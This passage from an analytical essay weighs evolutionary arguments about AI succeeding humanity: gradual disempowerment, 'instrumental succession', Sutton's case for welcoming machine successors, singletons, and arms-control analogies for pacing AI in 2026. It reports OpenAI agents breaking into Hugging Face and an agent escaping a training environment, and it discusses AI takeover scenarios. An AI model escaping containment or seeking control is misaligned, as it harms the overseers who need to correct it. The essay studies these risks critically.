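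The money for a good outcome would therefore exist, but the poorer majority would need enough political power to get it. The owners also depend on the state, since shares are worth nothing if no court enforces the owners' rights. And legal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects customs duties in the King's name, but the King doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money.

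The notes on the Alignment Forum argue that powerful people are unlikely to let themselves become figureheads. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to cooperate if the answer were yes. According to the notes, power will therefore probably become concentrated in a small group, unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what the people in charge want. The notes include a guess that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

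These are guesses, but it matters whether a few people stay in charge or nobody can control the machines. If a few people stay in charge, evolution has left most people's preferences with very little weight, but it hasn't overridden human preferences altogether. That may not console someone who has lost all influence, but it affects which remedies could work. Shared ownership or stronger democratic control might help against a human elite, but would do little if nobody could control the machines.

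The notes also make the best case they can for the opposite view. If about 20 frontier developers and several rival blocs were competing, leaders would find it harder to coordinate. People who profited from handing control to AI might adopt beliefs that justified it, and choose AI advisers that told them not to worry. Few people would want truthful advice, even though it would still be available.

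Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although he thinks history suggests that people would organise and fight. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

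People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such AI exists. By the same reasoning, telling people that machines will inevitably replace them could make their replacement more likely, because people seldom resist what they think they can't prevent.

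Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a rougher history than these scenarios describe, but not to expect the resistance to win. As Duvenaud points out, protesters have less leverage once nobody needs their work. A general strike while AI still depends on millions of technicians, drivers and builders could therefore force concessions that the same people might be unable to win 20 years later.

### Control handed over willingly

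*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes a transfer of control that begins with people getting what they want. Estep argues that today's leading language models have no fixed final goal and instead act on the goals of millions of users. Instrumental convergence explains why a system with a fixed final goal would seek power, so he argues that it doesn't straightforwardly apply to these models.

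But companies already do for their models much of what the theory predicted AIs would do for themselves. They protect the models from theft and interference, improve their abilities, stop rivals from making cheap copies, and acquire more chips, electricity and money. Estep expects companies to delegate more of these tasks to AI until the AI pursues them itself. He calls this the instrumental succession thesis.

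Estep compares the process to a car with two sets of controls. At first a person does all the driving and the automatic system learns from every action. The system gradually takes over until the person's steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because a company wouldn't plan the whole transfer in advance.

As evidence of the trend, he cites Anthropic's report that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work, but review is only a formality if the reviewers can't understand what they are approving.

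Estep's account explains how AI could come to pursue survival and resources without starting with a selfish motive or going through generations of natural selection. It is less convincing about why the transfer should become complete. Someone who hires a fund manager delegates every investment decision but can still dismiss the manager. The danger begins when people can't take the work back, either because they have lost the skills or because shutting the AI down would cause too much damage. A company could test whether it can still take the work back by running without its AI for a week.

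Estep proposes cooperating with the process and trying to shape it. He suggests that people might do best to help the major AI systems merge into one (a "singleton"), because an AI with no rivals would face little threat and have little reason to expand. He also wants people to merge with AI, and sees language models trained on human writing as an early stage of that merger. His idea of a merger is much looser than Rainey's, since people and AI needn't reproduce together.

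The proposal for a single system is risky. An AI might want more resources for reasons other than safety. One trying to cure every disease, for example, could always use more laboratories. If the merged system had bad goals, there would be no other AI of similar strength to stop it. Estep acknowledges that its goals might be hostile or indifferent to people, but treats a peaceful singleton as the default.

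### The case for welcoming successors

Some people think humans should accept, or even welcome, being succeeded by machines. Richard Sutton, who calls succession inevitable, is one of them. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it with courage and pride.

Sutton gave his reasons in the interview with Patel. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building intelligence would be a triumph of science and the humanities. It would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, life arose on planets, and living things are now designing other intelligent beings. He thinks we can choose whether to see these beings as strangers or as our offspring, whose achievements we would celebrate.

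He also objects to the idea that humans are entitled to control the future because they were here first. He thinks humanity's record is poor, so leaving humans in charge forever would not obviously be good. People disagree about what the future should be, and trying to impose one plan on everybody leads to conflict. He would prefer people to pursue their own goals and cooperate without central control.

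According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If an AI could suffer or had projects of its own, keeping it obedient just because it was made in a factory would be hard to justify.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared intelligent machines to offspring at length in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected them to inherit our culture and knowledge, work for us for a while, and then set out on their own while humanity faded away, as ageing parents do. He thought little of value need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us and might even preserve individual people. Moravec believed that a person is a pattern of mental activity, not a particular body, so a machine that continued the pattern would continue the person.

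This view is stronger than it may first appear. Every human generation already gives way to the next, and few people regard that as a tragedy. Having children also preserves little of a person's genetic makeup over many generations. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so a descendant ten generations later carries about 0.1% of an ancestor's on average. A machine that had learned from human books, jokes and arguments might be more like us, in ways we care about, than a distant descendant would be.

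Patel replied to Sutton that kinship isn't enough. If we knew the next generation of humans would be Nazis, we would worry about giving them power, even though they would be our children. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, by teaching them honesty and integrity without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. But parents can teach a child not to lie without universal agreement.

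Dying after one's children have grown up is also different from having those children take one's food and home. The comparison with parents supports a peaceful succession over many generations much better than a rapid one that leaves living people without what they need.

### From "is" to "ought"

In his abstract, Sutton moves from claiming that AI is an inevitable step to claiming that people should embrace it. The philosopher David Hume objected to this kind of move in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality often went from describing what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explanation. A conclusion about what ought to happen needs at least one premise about what is good or right, and a description of the world doesn't supply it.

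In Sutton's case, the missing premise would be something like "people should embrace whatever comes next in the development of the universe". That is hard to believe, because the Sun will eventually grow hot enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody has a duty to embrace that.

Inevitability does matter for deciding what to do. If nothing could prevent succession, trying to prevent it would be wasted effort, and people might do better to prepare for it. But the same is true of bad events. Everyone dies, and we still have doctors, because it matters when and how people die. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so even if it is inevitable, people still have a reason to influence how it happens. That fits poorly with his remark, quoted in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good".

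Thomas Henry Huxley, an English biologist and one of Darwin's most prominent defenders, warned in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that people confuse "fittest" with "best". If the northern hemisphere became much colder, he said, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae. They would survive because they suited the cold, not because they were better than oaks or roses in any other sense.

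Huxley accepted that evolution could explain how both kindness and cruelty arose. But since it explained both, he argued, it gave no reason to prefer either. Thieves and murderers follow nature as much as generous people do. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it. In an essay he added the following year, he compared society to a garden, where plants that could never survive in the wild flourish because a gardener keeps the weeds out.

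One objection is that gardeners and their morals are products of evolution too, so resisting evolution makes no sense. Huxley anticipated this objection. He agreed that moral behaviour was, strictly speaking, part of the evolutionary process, but argued that it could still oppose other parts of that process.

Hume's point also applies to opponents of succession. Evolving a wish to survive doesn't prove that humanity ought to last forever. *Alignment and succession*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, contains an argument that people don't have to prove this. On this view, people may pursue goals simply because they have them, and may protect themselves and their descendants without an "objective" justification.

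That is a reasonable answer to anyone who says people must give way because evolution, or the universe, requires it. It would be a weaker answer to an AI with interests of its own, since the AI could claim the same right to protect itself.

### The value of the successors

Successionists can avoid Hume's objection by arguing directly that the successors would be valuable. The podcaster Daniel Faggella takes this approach in a series of interviews, including one with Sutton titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. He asks what would make an intelligence a "worthy successor" to humanity and how people could create one. With this approach, the case for succession depends on several further claims.

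One is that the successors' lives would be good for them. An AI could write moving poems about joy without feeling anything. The economy of unconscious workers in Bostrom's scenario would win any evolutionary competition, but it is hard to see what would be good about it with nobody there to enjoy it. Someone who values knowledge or beauty for its own sake might disagree, but that view also needs a defence.

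Another claim is that replacing people would be better than sharing the world with them. Suppose the available energy could support a trillion good machine lives, and that supplying ten billion people would take 1% of it. If those people were left alone, the remaining energy could still support 990 billion machine lives. To justify replacing them, even someone who cared only about total value would need to show that the ten billion human lives were worth less than the ten billion machine lives that could replace them.

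The successionist must also explain why it would be right to sacrifice people for a larger total. Most people think it wrong to kill someone in order to replace them with a happier person. Sutton's objection to enslaving AIs is a reason to treat them fairly if they have interests, but it doesn't justify giving them control of the world. People could also avoid the problem by not building such AIs, as Hendrycks proposes for the next few decades.

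Competition wouldn't select for worthy successors either, so people would have to breed them for worthiness and be able to reject the bad ones. Anyone who hopes for a worthy successor therefore has a reason to want more human control over AI development, at least until that successor exists.

In *Alignment and succession*, a commenter suggests that someone might grow so fond of an AI that they chose it as their descendant instead of having a child. If nobody had tricked or pressured them, it would be hard to call this a defeat for human preferences. Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. But one person's choice can't settle the matter for a neighbour who wants human grandchildren and a world they can live in. A voluntary succession would need some way for people to refuse, but Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable starts from the claim that humanity has no way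 to make such a decision together.

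## Is selection really global, and can people change its terms?

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable relies on there being a worldwide competition in which no one enforces rules. People who share this view sometimes say that intelligence and control of resources are "selected at a global scale". The phrase suggests that selection acts on the world as a whole, which it can't do.

### One world, many competitors

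Humanity as a whole has no known rivals and no offspring, like the society-wide AI that Rainey and Hochberg imagined. In Price's equation, the covariance between copies and scores is always zero for a population with one member, so the transmission term accounts for every change. If humanity destroyed itself, that would be a catastrophe but not selection, because no better-adapted humanity would take its place.

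So-called global selection is competition among companies, states and technologies within one world. A worldwide market makes some of this competition harsher, because a chatbot that beats its rivals in one country can reach a hundred others within weeks, leaving the losers no separate market to survive in. But when only a dozen frontier developers compete, much of the outcome depends on chance, wherever their customers live, and a rule that applied to all twelve would cover the entire competition.

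Selection among states is weaker still. There are only about 200 of them, and conquest has permanently removed very few since 1945. They also don't reproduce in any regular way. Many new states form when empires and federations break up, so the number of successors a state leaves is a poor measure of its fitness. The Soviet Union left 15 when it collapsed in 1991.

States also copy one another, and copying can work much faster than selection. Suppose half the world's states rely heavily on AI and half don't. Each decade, 1% of the first group and 3% of the second collapse, and the survivors replace them in proportion to their numbers. After a century, the share that relies heavily on AI rises only from 50% to about 55%. Now suppose that no state collapses, but each decade a fifth of the states that don't rely heavily on AI copy those that do. After a century, the share is about 95%.

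Real states copy a great deal. Milner and Solstad write in *Technological Change and the International System* that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad. Copying makes states more alike, so selection among them has less variation to act on, but copying can still spread a technology everywhere. Weak selection among states therefore doesn't guarantee that people will keep control of AI.

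### How much competition leaves open

The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) how competition can push societies in a direction that nobody chose. Technological determinists think that technology drives history, while constructivists stress that people's interests and values shape each technology. Dafoe thinks both can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one company over five years will find managers arguing and designs that could easily have turned out differently. Across continents and over five centuries, though, societies without firearms or steam power either acquired them or lost ground to those that had them.

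Dafoe calls his explanation "military–economic adaptationism". People may invent and prefer many things, but military and economic competition limits which societies and technologies last. A country can reject a technology, but if that leaves it much weaker than its neighbours, it may lose its independence.

On this account, people have more choice when competition weakens. Japan's rulers let gun-making decline during more than two centuries of internal peace and limited foreign contact. After American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, Japan rearmed and industrialised within a few decades. Milner and Solstad similarly argue that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete, and that leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to help their countries adopt new technology faster.

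In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition leads to a world that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. He identifies three conditions that could each stop competitive pressure in principle: a world government, strong coordination among countries, or a strong advantage for defenders. A defensive advantage would work because a state that needs few resources to defend itself can refuse a dangerous technology, even if refusing makes it poorer than its neighbours. Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions.

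### A world with one decision-maker

The most complete remedy is a singleton, or single top-level authority. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as having the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI. Even a set of worldwide norms would count if it included effective means of enforcement. Companies could still compete under a singleton, as long as none could grow strong enough to overturn the rules.

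But an authority powerful enough to stop a harmful race could also stop many other things. When one country persecutes its citizens today, some can flee, and when it adopts a bad policy, its neighbours' success may reveal the mistake. Under a singleton, there would be no other country to flee to or compare with. Officials within it would still compete for promotion, and the winners might be better at gaining power than at using it well.

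Altman told the podcaster David Senra about a related worry, that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave everybody else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). OpenAI, which he runs, could obviously be one of those companies.

But stopping one dangerous race may not require a singleton. Countries can agree to limit a single technology, which changes what competition rewards without putting anyone in charge of everything else.

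### Four cases of restraint

Countries have made such agreements before. How relevant those agreements are to AI depends on whether the countries gave up something useful and could check that the others had done the same.

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, took effect in 1975. The United States gave up little, because it kept its nuclear weapons and because germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own troops. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992.

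Human cloning became a realistic prospect after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries banned it, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. Here too, competitors gave up little, because a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. No international body checks compliance, so countries rely on their own laws and on scientists' reluctance. A determined laboratory might still clone a baby, much as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui secretly edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, born in 2018.

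The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were much more useful. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Companies could sell substitutes, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

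Governments report their production of these chemicals, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because they can protect a country from invasion. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have nevertheless promised not to build them, though many of these countries have a nuclear-armed ally. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. International inspectors track nuclear material, and for years the United States and Russia inspected each other's bases. But North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. New START, the last treaty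 limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

AI is more like CFCs and nuclear weapons than like cloning, because restraint would mean giving up a lot of money and military power. Unlike CFCs, it has no harmless substitute. Large-scale training would be fairly easy to monitor, since it needs huge amounts of electricity and specialised chips that few companies can make. Copying a model's weights would be much harder to detect, so countries could verify a limit on the largest training runs more easily than the central control of AI reproduction that Müller and colleagues want.

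### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence that the company faced competitive pressure, but not that it had stopped wanting safeguards. A developer in the oversight game also gives up oversight, even though it would prefer that everyone keep it.

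Many people inside the industry did want to slow down. In July, employees of several AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed. The letter and the essay make it harder to argue that a race would simply give the racers what they want, but neither required any company to slow down.

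OpenAI did pause part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September an agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

These decisions are good evidence that a leading company can stop when it sees something go wrong, but they don't show that it would stop for a danger that hadn't yet appeared, or stay stopped for long. By late November, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. The race had continued, though the newer models may have been safer than the one OpenAI shelved.

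Anthropic's next step is a better test, because no accident prompted it. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it.

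Anthropic is probably giving up less than it seems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up some of the lost time. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's property. But the company has moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to areas such as safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

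Outsiders can't check much of this. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. He believes there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed it to investors in October and a false disclosure would carry legal risk. But he points out that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affected a future product and did not affect current sales.

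Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the blogger notes that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

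OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Developers could compare scores fairly only if they all used the same text and none of their models had seen it in training. Altman and Brockman recognise the coordination problem, but their proposal doesn't yet solve it because, as Constantin notes, OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

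Governments could provide the missing enforcement. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Amodei now argues that only a law would ensure wide compliance. He wants one that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, the same access for evaluators as for employees, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. The limit on self-improvement would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next.

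Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports regulation but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei calls halting development "infeasible and undesirable", so his proposed law would slow the race rather than end it.

### The United States and China

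ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes a common objection to such a law, that it would slow American developers and let Chinese ones overtake them. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely after American ones. They learn from American models' answers, published research and techniques already shown to work, so they would have less to learn from if American developers slowed down.

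Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead and works at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. A rival that worked independently would make 12 months' worth and cut the lead to one month. If half of the rival's progress came from following the leader, the speed of that half would halve too. The rival would then make nine months' worth, and the leader would still be four months ahead.

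The estimate weakens the claim that no country can safely act alone, at least for a while. But a country that slowed down for long enough would still lose its lead, and the followers might learn to manage without it. An agreement between the two governments would remove some of that risk.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. That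 hotline reduced the danger of a misunderstanding but did not limit either country's weapons.

On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules for AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But the next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

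The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that neither the United States nor China should launch a major military operation without a human involved. He also said the agreement would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. Four days earlier, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

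The promise on military AI has the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither side gives up much, since few leaders want a machine to start a war without them, and neither can easily see whether a person or a program made the other's decision. Even a person who had 30 seconds to approve an AI's plan would count as "involved". A limit on something inspectors could count, such as the chips in each country's largest data centres, would be much stronger evidence that the two rivals can change the terms of their competition.

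## How well has evolutionary reasoning predicted outcomes?

Sutton forecasts that machines will succeed people, and Hendrycks warns that selection will favour selfish AIs. Writers have made such forecasts since 1863, so some are old enough to check. Biologists have also tested evolutionary forecasts in laboratories and in the wild, with far better data than anyone has about AI.

### What a real prediction needs

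Nobody can test a forecast based on selection unless it states an environment, a measure of fitness, a time, and a result that would prove it wrong. Sutton gave no date for the succession to AI, so he can say it is still to come however long people stay in charge.

A narrower prediction could be tested. Suppose that, among AI agents that businesses can freely switch between, those that seldom ask for human approval account for 30% of use today. A forecast that their share will exceed 50% in two years would be wrong if it fell to 25%.

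"The fittest survive" is circular if "the fittest" just means "those that survive", so the claim needs a separate measure of fitness. The journalist Tom Bethell thought this problem made Darwin's theory empty, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould answered him in the 1976 essay *Darwin's Untimely Burial*, reproduced on communist.red. People make the same circular argument about AI if they call the model with the most users the fittest, then explain its popularity by its fitness.

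Gould's solution was to judge a design as an engineer would, before counting the survivors. Thick fur keeps an animal warm whether or not the animal has offspring, so observations could disprove the claim that furrier animals will become more common as the climate cools.

It also helps that biologists define fitness by expected offspring rather than actual offspring. If lightning kills the faster of two gazelles, the faster one may still have been fitter, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. But *fitness as a function* objects that calling sugar soluble does little to explain why it dissolves. A forecaster still has to find out what makes a variant fit, or measure its fitness in a separate trial.

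### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The American biologist Richard Lenski has run such trials since 1988, when he put identical *E. coli* bacteria in 12 flasks of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it multiplies a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The bacteria had reached 82,000 generations by 2025, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

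Researchers measure fitness by mixing a sample with a reference strain that forms colonies of a different colour, letting the two compete for a few days, and comparing their growth rates. These measurements can test the claim that the fittest survive. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes a flask where the claim failed. Of two competing lineages, the eventual winner was less fit in early samples but more likely to produce very helpful mutations later.

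Average fitness has been easier to forecast. Researchers fitted two curves to data from the first 50,000 generations. One curve approached an upper limit. The other kept rising, but ever more slowly:

fitness relative to the ancestor = (0.00515 × *t* + 1)^0.095

where *t* is the number of generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then compared both curves with the next 10,000 generations in nine of the flasks. The curve with a limit predicted that fitness would rise by 0.5%, and the other predicted 1.7%. It actually rose by 2.7%. The curve without a limit was closer, though it still seems to have been too cautious.

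All 12 populations became much fitter than their ancestor. Nobody had predicted that one would also begin to eat citrate, an ingredient of the broth that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. This happened in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, and the bacteria multiplied until the broth was visibly cloudier. Fifteen years later, no other population had begun to eat citrate (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

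The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so researchers could restart the population from 16 points in its history. They did this thousands of times. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability to grow on citrate again, so the ability must have depended on earlier mutations.

Competition mattered too. Blount and colleagues report that eating citrate would have helped the original bacteria slightly, but rivals that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outgrown any that ate it. Those improvements then made eating citrate harmful, until further mutations made it slightly useful again. By then, the rivals were improving more slowly.

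The environment also mattered. In another laboratory, where researchers selected intensely for the ability to eat citrate, bacteria gained it much sooner. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes the resulting argument as mostly about words. The result still has practical value for forecasters, because it shows that an outcome that is very rare under one set of conditions may be common under another.

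### Would life turn out the same way twice?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would reappear, even in a million replays, because small early accidents would send evolution down a different path. Biologists call this dependence on past accidents contingency.

Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argued that the results of evolution are remarkably predictable. His evidence was convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to the same problem. Flight, for example, evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the dinosaurs related to birds. He accepted that luck played a real part in the citrate experiment, but called it "of only parochial relevance" because most other microbes can already use citrate.

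That answer is good for a biologist who wants to know whether microbes in general will exploit a source of food, but less useful to someone who cares about one particular flask. People asking about the future of humanity also care about a single case, because they have only one world.

How often similar conditions lead to convergence is also hard to estimate. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but Blount and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many predators faced similar conditions without evolving them. New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats, produced flightless parrots and giant snails instead of close copies of animals found elsewhere. Elephants, octopuses and the human lineage each evolved only once. Anyone who claims that competition reliably leads to human-level intelligence is therefore generalising from a single case, although crows and dolphins are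 also intelligent.

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies and concluded that evolution is most repeatable when populations start out closely related. Even then, overall fitness is more predictable than the particular traits or mutations that produce it.

### Which introduced species will spread?

Biologists often have to forecast whether a plant or animal will spread if people bring it to a new country. An old rule of thumb held that about one introduced species in ten establishes itself in the wild, and that one in ten of those becomes a pest. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of introduced species established themselves and about half of those spread widely, a step similar to becoming a pest. About 25% of introduced species therefore spread widely, compared with the 1% the rule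 would have predicted.

Forecasts about individual species are harder still, because the same species can repeatedly fail to establish itself on a continent and then succeed. Several attempts to introduce European starlings to North America had failed before about 100 were released in New York's Central Park in 1890 and 1891, and the descendants of those birds spread across the continent.

Even a fairly accurate test will raise many false alarms when most species are harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 imported plants would become serious weeds, and a test correctly classifies 85% of the weeds and 85% of the harmless plants. It will catch 17 of the 20 weeds but also flag 147 harmless plants, so about nine in ten flagged plants will be harmless. The test may still be worth using if weeds cost far more than lost imports.

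One of the best signs that a species will spread is that it has already spread somewhere else. This sign comes from experience more than from theory, and it can't help with something new, such as feral AI, which has no record to examine.

### A failed forecast about people

Raymond Cattell, a British psychologist and eugenicist, made an unusually clear evolutionary forecast in the 1930s. He had found that children with lower scores on intelligence tests tended to come from larger families, and he concluded that the average score in Britain would fall by about three points a generation. When he tested a new group of ten-year-olds in Leicester 13 years after the first, the average had risen by just over one point.

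Cattell deserves credit for making a testable forecast and checking it. One problem was that he considered selection but ignored changes in schooling, health and familiarity with tests, which belong to the transmission term in Price's equation.

He had also measured selection badly, because his survey of children left out adults who had none. In 1962 an American study that included childless people found almost no link between intelligence and number of children. This cast doubt on even the direction of selection he thought he had observed.

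### Wright's law

Some forecasts about technology don't need evolutionary reasoning at all. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this pattern to the cost of other products:

cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

where *b* measures how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, *b* is about 0.32, and after ten doublings a unit costs about 11% as much as the first one did.

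In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws of how technology costs change, using data on 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the early data and used it to predict the rest. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It did slightly better than the assumption that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year.

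Farmer and a coauthor also predicted in 1991 that artificial organisms would probably emerge within 50 to 100 years. Nobody can prove that forecast wrong before 2091, while the next year's prices can disprove a forecast from Wright's law.

But Wright's law only predicts how much a machine will cost after a certain number have been built, not how many people will want one or what will happen to those whose work it does. Evolutionary writers are more interested in the last question, and their favourite example is the horse.

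### The fall of the working horse

The United States had about four million horses and mules in 1840. By 1900 there were more than 20 million, even though railways had spread across the country. Trains replaced horses on long journeys, but they also brought more goods to stations, and horses hauled those goods from there. Their number peaked at about 26 million around 1915. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining work, and by 1960 only about three million were left.

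Someone who predicted in 1840 that engines would replace horses would have been right eventually, but would have seemed wrong for 75 years. Knowing that engines compete with horses is not enough to predict the long rise in the number of horses or the sudden fall that followed.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economist Gregory Clark notes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Employers would have kept all the horses at some wage, he writes, but that wage wouldn't have paid for their feed. Wages could likewise fall below the cost of living for people whose only income comes from work that machines do more cheaply.

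People are very different from horses in other ways. Horses' owners decided how many foals to breed, and they bred fewer when the work disappeared. Employers don't decide how many children people have. Birth rates are low in many countries where wages are high, so they don't simply follow the demand for labour. Unlike horses, people can also own the machines that replace them, or vote to tax those machines.

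The decline of the horse is good evidence that demand for a kind of worker can collapse within a lifetime, but it gives little reason to think people would die out afterwards unless they had also lost their property and political power. Even the horse population has partly recovered, and the United States now has more than six million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them.

### Scoring Butler and Moravec

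In 1863, Samuel Butler predicted the general direction of machine development well. He expected machines to regulate themselves more and more, and they have. He also noticed that watches had been shrinking and that machines often become smaller as they improve, a pattern that computers later largely followed.

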